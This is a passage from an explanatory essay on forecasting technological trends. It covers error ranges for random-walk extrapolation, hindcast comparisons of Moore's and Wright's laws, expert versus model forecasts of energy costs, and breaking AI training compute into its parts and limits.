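The T term comes from future shocks, which past data can't predict, so it remains even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. The T²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift, which the forecast repeats every year. This term is small at short range, equals T when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back, and exceeds T after that.

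With m = 20, T = 10 and K = 0.15, the variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 5) = 0.3375, and the standard deviation is 0.58. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations, or 1.14, either way, which is a factor of 3.1. A central forecast of 100 therefore has a range of 32 to 312.

Now suppose that 0.15 is the standard deviation of the noise around a line fitted to the same 21 values. The usual regression formula gives the forecast a variance of 0.15² × (1 + 1/21 + 20²/770). The 1 is the noise in the forecast year, 1/21 reflects uncertainty about the line's height, and 20²/770 reflects uncertainty about its slope. The forecast date is 20 years from the middle of the data, and 770 is the sum of the squared distances of the 21 data years from the middle. The 95% range is a factor of 1.44 either way, from 69 to 144.

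### Shocks that carry over

Farmer and Lafond found that independent shocks don't describe their data well, because an unusually large change in one year tended to be followed by another in the same direction. They therefore let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + v(t) + θ × v(t − 1)

A shock v now has a lasting effect of (1 + θ) × v. With K as the standard deviation of the yearly changes, the variance of the forecast error becomes:

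K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (T + T²/m)]

When θ is zero, this reduces to the simpler formula. With Farmer and Lafond's value of 0.63, the long-range variance is nearly twice as large. Some of the correlation may come from how the data were recorded. Many series are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk over each year makes neighbouring changes more alike.

The table gives the 95% range as a factor to multiply or divide by, again with m = 20 and 0.15 for the noise or the yearly changes.

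| Years ahead | Fixed line | Random walk, independent shocks | Random walk, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.38 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.44 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 1.55 | 6.4 | 12 |

One year ahead, the three ranges are almost the same, so next year's result will rarely show which forecaster chose the right one.

These ranges treat K as known, but the forecaster has to estimate it from the same few steps. The errors then follow a Student distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution. With 20 past steps, this only raises the factor from 3.1 to 3.4. With five, the factor is about 10 even if the shocks are independent, because T²/m at ten years is 20 instead of 5 and the range extends 2.78 standard deviations instead of 1.96.

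Collecting data more often doesn't solve this problem. Splitting five years into 60 monthly steps gives a better estimate of the size of the shocks, but the estimate of the drift still depends on the first and last values. A trend in AI can include dozens of models and still cover only a few years.

### Telling noise from shocks

The scatter around a fitted line is a poor guide to whether the line is the right description. If a random walk with independent shocks of 0.15 produced the 21 values, a line fitted to them would typically show scatter of about 0.19. A forecaster who treated this scatter as noise would give a 95% range of about 1.6 either way for ten years ahead, but the outcome would fall outside that range about half the time.

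The opposite mistake, applying the random-walk formula to noise around a fixed line, makes the range too wide. If the noise is 0.15, yearly changes have a standard deviation of 0.21, because each change includes the noise from two years. With 0.21, the random-walk formula gives a factor of 5 when 1.44 would have been enough, and hardly any result could count against a forecast with a range that wide.

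A simple check is to compare changes over one year with changes over four. If the data scatter around a fixed trend line, both vary by about the same amount, since each change includes only the noise at its start and end dates. In a random walk with independent shocks, four-year changes have twice the standard deviation of one-year changes, because it grows with the square root of time. But 20 years of data contain only five separate four-year periods, and Farmer and Lafond note that most technology series are too short for formal tests of this kind.

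The direction of successive changes is also evidence. With noise around a fixed line, an unusually high year is usually followed by a drop back, which corresponds to a θ of −1. Farmer and Lafond estimated θ separately for 53 technologies and set aside eight estimates of exactly 1 or −1 as probable failures of the method. Of the remaining 45 estimates, 35 were positive, and the average of all 45 was 0.27.

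This favours lasting shocks, but five of the eight discarded estimates were −1, the value that a fixed line with independent noise would produce. Those five series had only 8 to 18 yearly values, so the estimates may have reached −1, the limit of their range, only because there was so little data.

### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond also tested their formula on forecasts. They collected 66 series of costs and prices, from transistors and DNA sequencing to chemicals and beer, and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. For each series, they went back to every possible year, estimated the drift and K from the five yearly changes up to that point, and forecast up to 20 years ahead wherever later data existed, which produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the estimated K so they could pool errors from products as different as milk and transistors.

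Many of these forecasts overlap, so they amount to far fewer than 6,391 independent tests. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond used their model to generate artificial copies of the whole data set, repeated the hindcasts on them, and checked whether the real errors looked like those from the artificial data.

The squared errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts. But under the assumption of independent shocks, the formula predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. With θ set to 0.63, the predictions were good at nearly all horizons, though somewhat too low one and two years ahead.

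The pooled errors were also close to the predicted Student distribution. Depending on the measure, 16% to 21% of the artificial data sets deviated from it more than the real data did. When θ was set to 0.25, about the average of the individual estimates, only 0.1% to 1.1% deviated more.

The match in the overall size of the errors is weak evidence, because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to produce it. The match in how the errors grew over 20 horizons is stronger evidence, because adjusting a single number could easily have failed to reproduce that growth. The gap between 0.25 and 0.63 may mean that θ also reflects something else, such as a drift that changes over time.

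The choice of technologies may also make the method look better than it is. The 13 excluded series include crude oil and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Someone forecasting at the time couldn't have known which technologies would fail to improve. Farmer and Lafond found the same pattern when they dropped a random half of the 53, but that test doesn't address the effect of excluding the other 13. Even among the 53, progress tended to be slower than forecast at the longest horizons, although the bias was not statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead.

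Errors shrank as the number of past steps, m, rose from 4 to 16, which supports using a long history when one exists. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement in logs. Milk improved by 0.02 a year with a K of 0.02, and transistors by 0.50 a year with a K of 0.24. A K borrowed from a slow technology will therefore probably give too narrow a range for a fast one.

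Training compute is hard to place on this scale because it isn't a cost and it grows 5x a year (1.6 in natural logs), almost twice as fast as the fastest technology in the sample. The error formula is still a useful benchmark for other methods, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) applies it to forecasts based on cumulative production.

### The solar forecast against later prices

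As an example, Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar modules, the panels without installation. They started from $0.82 per watt in 2013, with 33 past steps, a drift of −0.10, a K of 0.15 and a θ of 0.63. They estimated a chance of about 5% that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

For 2025, their method gives a central forecast of about $0.25 in 2013 dollars. The next table shows how the 95% range around that forecast depends on what the 0.15 represents.

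| Assumption | 95% range for 2025, in 2013 dollars |
|---|---|
| Noise of 0.15 around a fixed line | $0.18 to $0.34 |
| Random walk, independent shocks | $0.075 to $0.81 |
| Random walk, θ = 0.63 | $0.05 to $1.23 |

The *International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics* (2026), an annual industry report, gives an average spot price of $0.09 per watt at the end of 2025. Adjusted for the nearly 40% rise in US consumer prices since 2013, that is about $0.065 in 2013 dollars. This is about a quarter of the central forecast and falls within only the widest of the three ranges. Farmer and Lafond's method had given roughly a 5% chance of a price that low or lower.

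One outcome can't show whether a 95% range is well calibrated, and this outcome also depends on which price is used. In May 2026, a common type of high-efficiency module sold for $0.14 per watt in Europe, according to PV Tech's *European solar module prices climb as buyer confidence rebounds* (2026). That is about $0.10 in 2013 dollars, which falls within both random-walk ranges for 2026.

The recent fall in prices could again be either noise or a shock. ITRPV attributes the steep drop in 2024 partly to overcapacity and the slight rise in 2025 to market regulation in China. If overcapacity was the main cause of the drop, some of it may reverse, as a fixed-line forecaster would expect, but if the main cause was cheaper manufacturing, forecasts should start from the new low price. PV Tech reports that European prices kept rising during 2026, which somewhat supports a partial reversal, though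 those prices were still less than half the central forecast.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the average step stays the same. If the quantity is approaching a ceiling, the forecast will be too high, and by more each year. Several of the 53 trends in the hindcasts broke, so a θ of 0.63 already allows for an ordinary amount of change in the average step. A range based on the scatter around a fitted curve doesn't include this allowance, and Farmer and Lafond cite several studies that found ranges of that kind too narrow.

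A change of definition can also look like a shock. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) joins three sources. The last covers European prices from 2010 onwards and switches from one type of module to a general price index in late 2013. A jump at either change would increase the estimated K even if no manufacturer's prices had changed. The remedy is to use years that both definitions cover to convert one to the other, rather than to widen the range.

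New causes are harder to allow for because the data may contain nothing like them. For example, a ban on exporting chips or a new way of making them could permanently change the drift. The forecaster can allow for such changes by combining models, weighting their probabilities as with the curves in the previous section. The 95% range then runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the combined forecast.

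Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to the fixed line and the random walk with independent shocks. Ten years ahead, the fixed line's range is a factor of 1.44, the random walk's is a factor of 3.1, and the mixture's is a factor of 2.6. Averaging the two ranges on the log scale would give a factor of only 2.1, and under the forecaster's weights the outcome would fall outside that range about 10% of the time.

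Mixing can also make a range lopsided. Suppose a quantity grows by 0.3 a year in logs, or 20x over ten years, and the random walk gives a range from 6.4x to 63x. If the forecaster then assigns a 20% chance to growth half as fast, with the same shocks, the mixed range runs from 2.3x to 59x. The lower end falls by almost two-thirds, while the upper end hardly moves. Multiplying K by a safety factor would have raised the upper end too, although a possible slowdown doesn't make very fast growth more likely.

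The weights are partly a matter of judgement, but the forecaster can start from how often comparable trends have broken over a similar number of years. Publishing the weights lets a critic substitute others and see how much the range changes. A break with a 2% probability will barely move a 95% range, however large it is, so a forecaster who takes such a break seriously should state its probability separately.

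## Testing rival methods on past data

A forecaster who has chosen a curve and an error range can use hindcasts to check how well those choices would have worked in the past. Farmer and Lafond used hindcasts to check a formula for the size of errors, but forecasters can also use them to choose between rival methods, as long as the test doesn't favour one of them.

### A fair hindcast

1. Write down each method in full, including its rules for picking a start date, dropping outliers and fitting the curve.
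2. Cut the data at many past dates, and refit every method at each cut from the earlier data alone.
3. Forecast several horizons from each cut, such as 1, 5 and 10 years.
4. Measure each error as the logarithm of the forecast divided by the outcome.
5. Score the stated error ranges with a proper scoring rule, one that rewards forecasters for stating their true probabilities.
6. Put a simple benchmark through the same test.

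Step 1 is the easiest to get wrong. Nobody can test the rule "start the series where growth changed" until it includes a way to find the change. Someone who proposes a curve with a bend in 2018 already knows about the bend, but the method can't use that knowledge when it is tested with only the data up to 2016.

Testing a method from only one cutoff date can make a good method look bad. For example, AlphaGo Zero was an outlier, and a forecast that starts from it overshoots GPT-3's training compute by a factor of almost 30, even with a doubling time of 5.7 months.

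The average signed log error shows whether a method is biased, and the average absolute or squared log error shows how far off it usually is.

One proper scoring rule for a 95% range adds the width of the range to 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, both in natural logs. Lower scores are better. The ten-year ranges from the previous section extend a factor of 1.44 either way for the fixed line and 3.1 for the random walk, so their widths are 0.73 and 2.26. If the outcome is 1.2 times the central forecast, both ranges contain it and the narrow one scores better. If the outcome is twice the central forecast, it falls outside the narrow range by 0.33, which raises that range's score to about 14, while the wide range still scores 2.26.

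The multiplier is 2 divided by the 5% chance of a miss. With that value, forecasters expect their best score when they state the range they actually believe. Counting how often outcomes fall inside the ranges doesn't give them this incentive, because a forecaster could be right 95% of the time by stating absurdly wide ranges 19 times out of 20 and an absurdly narrow one the twentieth time.

The benchmark shows whether an error is large for the quantity being forecast. Missing by a factor of 1.5 over ten years would be poor for milk but excellent for transistors. A random walk with drift is a sensible benchmark for a technology trend because it needs only the first and last values of the series. A method with more parameters is justified only if it forecasts better than this benchmark.

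### Why a close fit is a weaker test

A close fit only shows that a curve can follow data the forecaster has already seen. Cross-validation is stricter because the forecaster leaves some points out and predicts them from the rest. But the forecaster usually chooses these points at random, so the prediction for 2015 can use the values for 2014 and 2016.

Filling a gap in past data is much easier than forecasting. If a quantity follows a random walk with yearly shocks of about 15%, an estimate of a missing value from the years on either side will typically be about 11% off. A forecast ten years ahead, based on 20 past yearly changes, will typically miss by a factor of 1.8. A ranking of methods by how well they fill gaps may therefore not hold for forecasting.

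S-curves need particular care because a hindcast with only late cuts, when almost any method would find the ceiling, would make them look dependable. A fair test of any S-curve has to include cuts from when growth still looked exponential and the ceiling was hard to estimate. Tsai and colleagues found that growth curves, the family that includes the logistic, remained popular in technology forecasting over the past decade, and that hybrids using machine learning had begun to appear. They say more evidence is needed to determine whether the hybrids are better.

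### Why overlapping forecasts count for less

If a series contains 30 yearly changes and a method needs five of them for its fit, a forecaster can make ten-year forecasts from 16 cut dates. But forecasts from neighbouring cuts share nine of their ten years, so one bad year can distort up to ten of them. If the yearly shocks are independent, the 16 forecasts provide about as much information about the method's average error as two non-overlapping forecasts would.

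The same shock can also affect different technologies. A jump in energy prices, for example, raises the cost of many chemicals. To deal with this, researchers can run the same hindcasts on artificial data, as Farmer and Lafond did, or estimate the correlation between forecast errors and allow for it.

### Six formulas on 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) took the second approach in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, which compared six formulas for the cost of a technology. They used "Moore's law" broadly, for any cost that falls exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, also called the experience curve, unit cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production (all the units ever made) doubles.

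| Formula | What the cost depends on | Result in the hindcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production up to the previous year | Close to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Slightly worse than Wright at long horizons |
| Goddard | This year's production | Worst at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | This year's production and earlier cumulative production | Worst at long horizons |
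| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Dropped for large, erratic errors |

The researchers included every series they could find that had at least ten unbroken years of data on both cost and production and whose unit kept the same function throughout. The resulting 62 technologies came from chemicals, hardware, energy and other fields, and each had 10 to 39 years of data. At every possible cut date, the researchers fitted each formula to the earlier data by least squares on logarithms and forecast all the later years.

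The five formulas that remained in the comparison produced 37,745 errors, or 7,549 each. These errors come from only 62 series and overlap heavily, so Nagy and colleagues used a statistical model that allows errors with nearby cut dates or target dates to be correlated.

The typical forecast error was about 10% one year ahead, a factor of 1.5 at ten years and a factor of 3 at 20 years. The choice of formula made little difference. If the formulas with the slowest and fastest error growth among the five start with the same error, their typical errors reach factors of 1.5 and 1.6 at ten years, and 2.7 and 3.5 at 20 years. Moore's law performed worse than Wright's law, but the difference was only borderline significant.

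Forecast errors depended much more on the technology than on the choice of law. They grew faster in some series than in others, so the typical ten-year error ranged from a factor of about 1.2 to about 2.2. People who disagree about which law to apply to a technology may therefore be arguing over the smaller source of uncertainty in their forecasts.

### Why the two laws nearly tie

Sahal gave the explanation in 1979. Write Moore's law as y = B × e^(−mt), where y is the unit cost, t is time and m is the rate at which cost falls. Suppose that cumulative production x also grows exponentially, so that x = A × e^(gt). Then:

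1. Solving the production formula for time gives t = ln(x/A) / g.
2. Putting this into Moore's law gives y = B × (x/A)^(−m/g).
3. This is Wright's law, with cost proportional to x^(−w) and w = m/g.

The argument also works in reverse, so the two laws give the same cost on every date as long as production keeps growing at rate g.

If cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, w is 0.32. When cumulative production grows steadily by 40% a year, cost is multiplied each year by 1.4^(−0.32), or 0.90, a fall of about 10%. With production growth of 10% a year, cost falls only about 3% a year. Someone who knew only the cost series from a period of 40% growth would keep predicting a 10% annual fall, whatever happened to production.

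The laws part when growth changes, but they part slowly. Suppose annual production has grown 40% a year for a long time and its growth suddenly drops to 10%. Cumulative production still grows 31% in the following year, because the latest years' output is large compared with everything made before. With today's cost set at 100, the forecasts are:

| Years after the change | Moore's law | Wright's law |
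|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 92 |
| 3 | 72 | 80 |
| 5 | 58 | 71 |
| 10 | 34 | 56 |

After ten years the forecasts differ by a factor of 1.7, slightly less than the standard deviation of a ten-year forecast error, which was a factor of 1.8 with shocks of the size used in the previous section. Ten years of data from one industry, even one that slowed drastically, would not reliably show which law was right. That would take many such industries, and Nagy and colleagues say their database doesn't contain enough. They suspect that Moore's law would do significantly worse over longer periods, partly because their earlier work had found faster-than-exponential progress in information technology.

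Sahal's argument also explains why the Nordhaus formula, which contains both time and production, failed. Suppose that, in logs, cumulative production grows by 0.3 a year and cost falls by 0.1. The formula fits these data equally well if the whole fall is due to time, if it is all due to production, or if time raises cost by 0.2 a year while production lowers it by 0.3. If production growth then drops to 0.1, the three versions predict a fall of 0.1 a year, a fall of 0.03 and a rise of 0.1, respectively. Which version results from the fitting depends on noise in the data.

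### The near-tie with other methods and data

Nagy and colleagues had forecast from a fitted line rather than from the latest observation, which can make a large difference. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies, using random-walk versions of both laws. They used five yearly changes for each fit and forecast up to 20 years ahead. Wright's law again forecast slightly better, mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts. When one law badly overestimated a cost, the other usually did too.

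They also worked out when Wright's law should outperform rival methods. If the law is true, its forecasts improve when production growth is erratic, because the forecaster can then see how cost responds to fast and slow growth. But most of this variation is smoothed out in cumulative production, which sums over all past years. If annual production grows about 10% a year with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the growth of cumulative production has a standard deviation of only about 2 points.

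In nine of the 51 technologies, the growth of cumulative production varied considerably, with a standard deviation above 0.1 in logs. By the published estimates, Wright's law explained more of the yearly change in cost in five of the nine, and Moore's law explained more in the other four. Wright's law was clearly better for titanium sponge, while Moore's law was better for laser diodes, whose production growth was the most erratic of all. These figures measure fit to the full series, so they are weaker evidence than a hindcast, but they give no sign that Wright's law outperforms Moore's law when production growth varies, which is when it has the best chance to.

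Wright's law also had an advantage because Lafond and colleagues gave it the actual production of the years it was forecasting, which a real forecaster would not know. They consider Moore's law simpler and almost as accurate for forecasts tied to a date under business as usual. When they assumed that solar production would keep growing at its past rate, the forecast log price of solar modules fell by 0.1209 a year under one law and 0.1213 under the other.

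When a forecaster has to supply the production figures, those figures can dominate the result. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* reports that battery packs have become 28% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, that production has grown 60% a year, and that the two trends together imply a price of $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. The price was about $100 in 2024. If cumulative production grew 60% a year until 2050, the price would fall 20% a year, to around 30 cents. A price of $27 corresponds to only four more doublings in 26 years, so the forecast presumably relies on production growth slowing sharply. A critic of the forecast should examine that assumption before questioning the 28% learning rate.

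Wright's law also leaves open whether producing one variant of a technology, or producing it in one region, lowers costs for others. According to *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, this assumption can materially change forecasts even when the learning rate is the same. A hindcast of Wright's law therefore tests only one version of it.

Some comparisons have ended in a near-tie, but Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Alberth that found the experience curve vastly superior to a time trend. That study used different data and measured its forecast horizons in doublings of production instead of years. They also cite work that counts against Wright's law, on fields where costs fell exponentially although experience did not grow exponentially.

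The difference matters for policy, even though the two laws performed almost equally well. If production causes cost to fall, a government can make a technology cheaper by subsidising its use, but it can't if cost depends only on time, as under Moore's law. Lower prices also increase sales, so production would rise as cost fell even if manufacturers learned nothing from making more. A hindcast can't separate these explanations as long as production grows steadily.

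### Rockets as a test case

Space launches are one case in which growth did change. *From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) compiles the costs of 4,405 launches from 1960 to 2025. Rockets' annual payload capacity to orbit grew by an average of 4% a year from 2000 to 2019 and has grown by 31% a year since 2020. Over the whole period, Wright's law accounts for 79% of the variation in the log of cost and Moore's law for 74%.

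Both figures measure fit, but Terzi and Nicoli also ran a hindcast. They fitted Wright's law to the data up to 2015 and forecast costs up to 2025 under several scenarios for payload growth. Forecasts from the best scenario, which extended the average growth of the previous 30 years, stayed within the model's error margins until 2023. The test suggested that the method underestimates how fast costs fall.

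That is weak support for Wright's law, because the test had only one cut date and some of the error may come from the payload scenarios. Under the law, cost should fall by a constant percentage with each doubling, but Terzi and Nicoli estimate that it fell 17% during the Cold War and 44% afterwards. A forecaster in 1990 who extended the 17% rate would have predicted costs far above the real ones, even knowing every later launch in advance.

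### Experts against models

Forecasters can also ask specialists instead of fitting a formula. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested both approaches on six energy technologies. They compared actual costs in 2019 with the ranges experts had given in formal surveys and with forecasts from four models based on Moore's or Wright's law. The models used only data from before each forecast date, which was at most ten years before 2019.

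The models' ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. CMCC, a climate research centre involved in the work, reports in its summary *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the models' median forecasts were also closer to the outcome for five of the six technologies. Part of the advantage in coverage may reflect wider ranges, because when Meng and colleagues used both approaches to forecast costs in 2030, the experts generally gave the narrower ranges. A scoring rule that penalizes wide ranges would show how much of the advantage remains.

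Median forecasts from both experts and models were above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suspect the cause was structural change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. If so, the six results are far from independent. Even if they were independent, and each forecast was equally likely to be too high or too low, at least five of the six would be too high 11% of the time. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that technology forecasts in general are too pessimistic. The researchers also warn against concluding that models beat experts in all or most cases.

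The finding about narrow ranges has wider support. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) notes that retrospective reviews have found many expert forecasts inaccurate and seriously overconfident. Experts were too pessimistic about batteries, for example. A database of 1,100 expert forecasts pointed to prices of about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a level the market reached in 2024.

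A new technology, however, has no track record for a model to use. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a way to combine the two approaches. Experts rate only what they know at first hand, which is how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation has to be customised. A researcher then looks up how fast the costs of similar technologies have fallen. When the method's developers tested it on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

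### Technologies that are missing from the data

All these tests use samples that favor successful technologies. Nagy and colleagues required ten years of cost and production figures, so a product that failed in its third year could not be included. Many of the series also come from published papers on experience curves, whose authors had reason to choose products with a clear curve. Lafond and colleagues kept only technologies with falling costs and growing production, and they acknowledge that their sample is probably strongly biased.

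Nagy and colleagues argue that biases are more likely to be random, and so to partly cancel, across many independent data sets. This works for measurement errors, which can go either way, but not for selection bias, because leaving out failures makes progress look steadier in every sample.

A better defence is that the bias affects both laws, so their ranking may still be right even if the error ranges are too narrow. This is plausible for most pairs of methods. It is less convincing for Moore's law and Wright's law, because their forecasts differ when a technology's production stagnates or shrinks, and the selection rules remove many such cases.

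Another defence is that products that vanish within a few years don't belong in the comparison, because forecasters usually extrapolate technologies that have already improved for a decade or more. But technologies that improved for decades and then stopped do belong in it. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) shows that the cost of building a coal-fired power plant in the United States fell from 1902 to 1970. It then rose until 1990, at least partly because of pollution controls, and levelled off. A forecaster in 1970 would have had almost 70 years of falling costs to extend.

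The solution is to choose series using only what people knew at each cut date. A series with ten years of significant improvement by 1970 enters the test in 1970 and stays in, whatever happened next.

### Checking published forecasts of training compute

Anyone can check a published growth rate against later data without a hindcast, and nobody can have adjusted the method to fit the outcome. Three of the training compute growth rates described earlier are old enough for a rough check against Epoch AI's current figure of 5x a year since 2020. The last column compares only the growth rates, as if each forecaster had started from the right level.

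| Published rate | Growth factor | Error after four years |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018: largest training runs | 11.5x a year | 28 times too high |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022: most models | 4.3x a year | 1.8 times too low |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022: very large models | 2.3x a year | 22 times too low |

The check is imperfect because the 5x figure applies to the top five language models, a different set from any used in the three forecasts, and its period overlaps with the data from 2022. Still, all three forecasts extend an exponential, so the choice of curve can't explain why they differ so much. The errors come from the choice of models and dates. The rate for very large models did much worse than the rate for most models, even though it seems the natural choice for forecasting the largest training runs.

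A hindcast of compute or AI capabilities should therefore treat the rule for selecting models as part of the method and repeat that selection at every cutoff date. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves addressed the choice of curve. Short data series limit any such test. METR's time horizon data begin in 2019, so an initial fit to three years of data leaves room for only two separate two-year forecasts by early 2026.

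## Breaking the trend into its causes and limits

Because there is so little past AI data to test forecasts against, forecasters often look at the causes of growth. In a method called decomposition, they split the growing quantity into parts, forecast each part separately and multiply the results. Supporters want to identify which part will reach its limit first, while critics prefer to extend the total because each additional forecast can add error.

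### Training compute as a product

Training compute is the product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × duration

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. Nesov (2025) estimated in *Slowdown After 2028* that an OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, would have 400,000 to 500,000 Nvidia chips in 2026, each capable of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 450,000 such chips running for three and a half months (9.2 million seconds) perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations.

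| Part | GPT-4, 2022 | Abilene, 2026 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 24,000 | 450,000 | 2.1x a year |
| Peak operations per second per chip | 0.3 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7x a year |
| Utilisation (assumed) | 40% | 40% | 1x |
| Duration (assumed) | 3.5 months | 3.5 months | 1x |

The growth factors multiply to about 3.5x a year. Nesov holds training time fixed, but Epoch AI estimates from 38 of the largest language models that it has grown 1.4x a year since 2020. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.4 gives about 5, the growth factor Epoch AI measures for total training compute. The match is partly luck, since one company's plans need not follow the trend for the top five models, but it suggests that the calculation omits no large factor.

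Duration can't grow at this rate for long. At 1.4x a year, four-month runs would grow to 21 months in five years. If runs stop getting longer and the other factors keep growing at the same rates, training compute will grow 5/1.4, or about 3.6x a year. After four years, it would be 163 times higher instead of 625 times. Developers could make up the difference by increasing the number of chips 2.9x a year instead of 2.1x.

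The best reason to break a trend into its parts is that one part may have a limit that past totals don't show. Extending a straight line through total training compute would miss such a limit.

### What decomposition can get wrong

Estimating each part separately also adds error. Suppose a forecaster's estimates of the four yearly growth factors are each typically off by 10%, independently. The variances of the logs add, so the product is typically off by about 20% a year, and by a factor of 2.2 after four years. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x for the growth factor of the total, which implies a typical error of about 12% a year, or a factor of 1.6 after four years. A forecaster with no special knowledge of any part does better to extrapolate the total directly.

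Another danger is that when one source of growth runs out, people find a replacement. A developer who can't build a large enough data centre can spread one training run over several, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. In the earlier example of Nvidia's GPUs, a forecaster who extended only the gains from manufacturing would have missed all the other sources of speed.

The parts may also depend on each other. Nesov expects chips to keep offering about 1.4x more computing per dollar each year even after spending on AI levels off. A reader of *Slowdown After 2028* objected that spending on chips pays for the research that improves them, so price-performance might stall when spending does. Nesov answered that price-performance had kept improving for decades, even though nobody could ever predict far ahead what would drive it. In effect, he extended this part of his decomposition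 as a trend because he had no better account of it.

A second decomposition that uses different factors can serve as a check. Nesov multiplied growth in spending by growth in computing per dollar. Another reader multiplied growth in three factors: the computing speed of a square millimetre of chip, the area of AI chips the world produces, and the share of those chips that one training run uses. For the years up to 2028, the result was 1.35 × 1.65 × 1.5, or 3.3x a year, close to Nesov's 3.55x. For the years after 2028, in a world without transformative AI, the reader expected 1.56x a year and Nesov 1.4x.

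They first considered whether the difference came from Nvidia's profit margins, which competition might shrink. Nesov calculated that lower margins could cut at most 2.8 years from the 22.5 needed for a 2,000-fold increase in compute. He then let investment grow by 1.1x a year instead of holding it flat, and they settled on compute growth of about 1.55x a year. Each had seen the other's numbers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent match would be. But the exchange showed that much of the gap came from assuming flat spending.

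### Reasoning from the difficulty of tasks

Some forecasters of AI abilities want to drop the past trend. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that forecasters should start from a task's difficulty, judged by what the human brain needs to perform it. Erdil mainly objects that extrapolation ties forecasts to the tasks AI can already do. For instance, in an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne predicted that computers would be good at tasks whose rules a programmer could write down, but language models now do many tasks without anyone understanding the steps.

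Erdil makes the same complaint about a 2024 estimate by the economist Acemoglu, who put AI's effect on economic output at 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu broke the effect into three factors, assuming that language models could affect about 20% of tasks, that automation would pay off for 23% of those, and that the saving on each would be about 15%. Erdil finds the estimate reasonable for a slightly better version of the AI of 2024. But it leaves out every task that AI could not yet attempt, and he expects most of the gains to come from those tasks.

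His own method begins with the brain, which performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. Over the billion seconds before a person turns 30, that makes 10²⁴ operations, fewer than the largest AI training runs now use. Developers also have enough data for most tasks. Erdil concludes that they still lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, and he estimates the chance that they will find one:

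1. Developers have so far spent at most 10³⁰ operations on the search.
2. Evolution can't have used more than about 10⁴⁵, so that much must be enough.
3. The amount needed is equally likely to fall in any of the 15 powers of ten in between.
4. Total spending on the search will grow about 1,000-fold by 2030, which covers three of the 15, or 20%.

He halves this to 10% to allow for mistakes in the model. He thinks the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 is higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. The result depends heavily on the upper bound. If 10³⁵ operations were certain to be enough, the same growth would cover three of the five powers of ten, and the chance would be 60%. No past measurement of AI helps to choose between the two bounds.

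Simple extrapolation has a better record where a series already exists. In the comparison of energy technologies, models that extended past costs captured the outcome more often than experts did. Erdil himself accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for predicting how fast AI will improve at tasks it can already do to some degree. Most of his examples of failure involve people who misjudged which tasks AI would take on, not fitted curves that missed. A forecaster of training compute has years of data to extend, while someone predicting when robots will do housework has almost none and has to reason from how hard the task is.

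### How long a training run can last

Duration is the part of training compute with the clearest limit, because a developer with a deadline can gain by starting later. Epoch AI's *The longest training run* argues that waiting gives access to better chips but leaves less time to use them. Suppose delaying the start makes each second of training more productive, at a continuous rate g. A run that starts at time s and ends at the deadline T achieves an amount of training proportional to e^(gs) × (T − s). This is largest when the run's length, T − s, equals 1/g.

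With hardware progress alone, at a g of 0.281, the best length for a training run is 3.55 years. Better algorithms are another reason to wait, so they shorten it. Epoch AI's more recent estimate uses growth of 1.35x a year for hardware and 3x for algorithms, so g is ln 1.35 + ln 3, or 1.4. This gives a limit of 8.6 months, usually rounded to nine. If training time keeps growing 1.4x a year, the largest runs will reach that length in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

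Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, which may be an early draft, assumes that training runs can last at most one year and estimates that they will reach this limit in March 2029. The main interval for that date is February 2028 to November 2030, but the overview gives 2026 to 2036.

| | Nine-month limit | One-year limit |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the limit | Calculated from rates of progress | Assumed |
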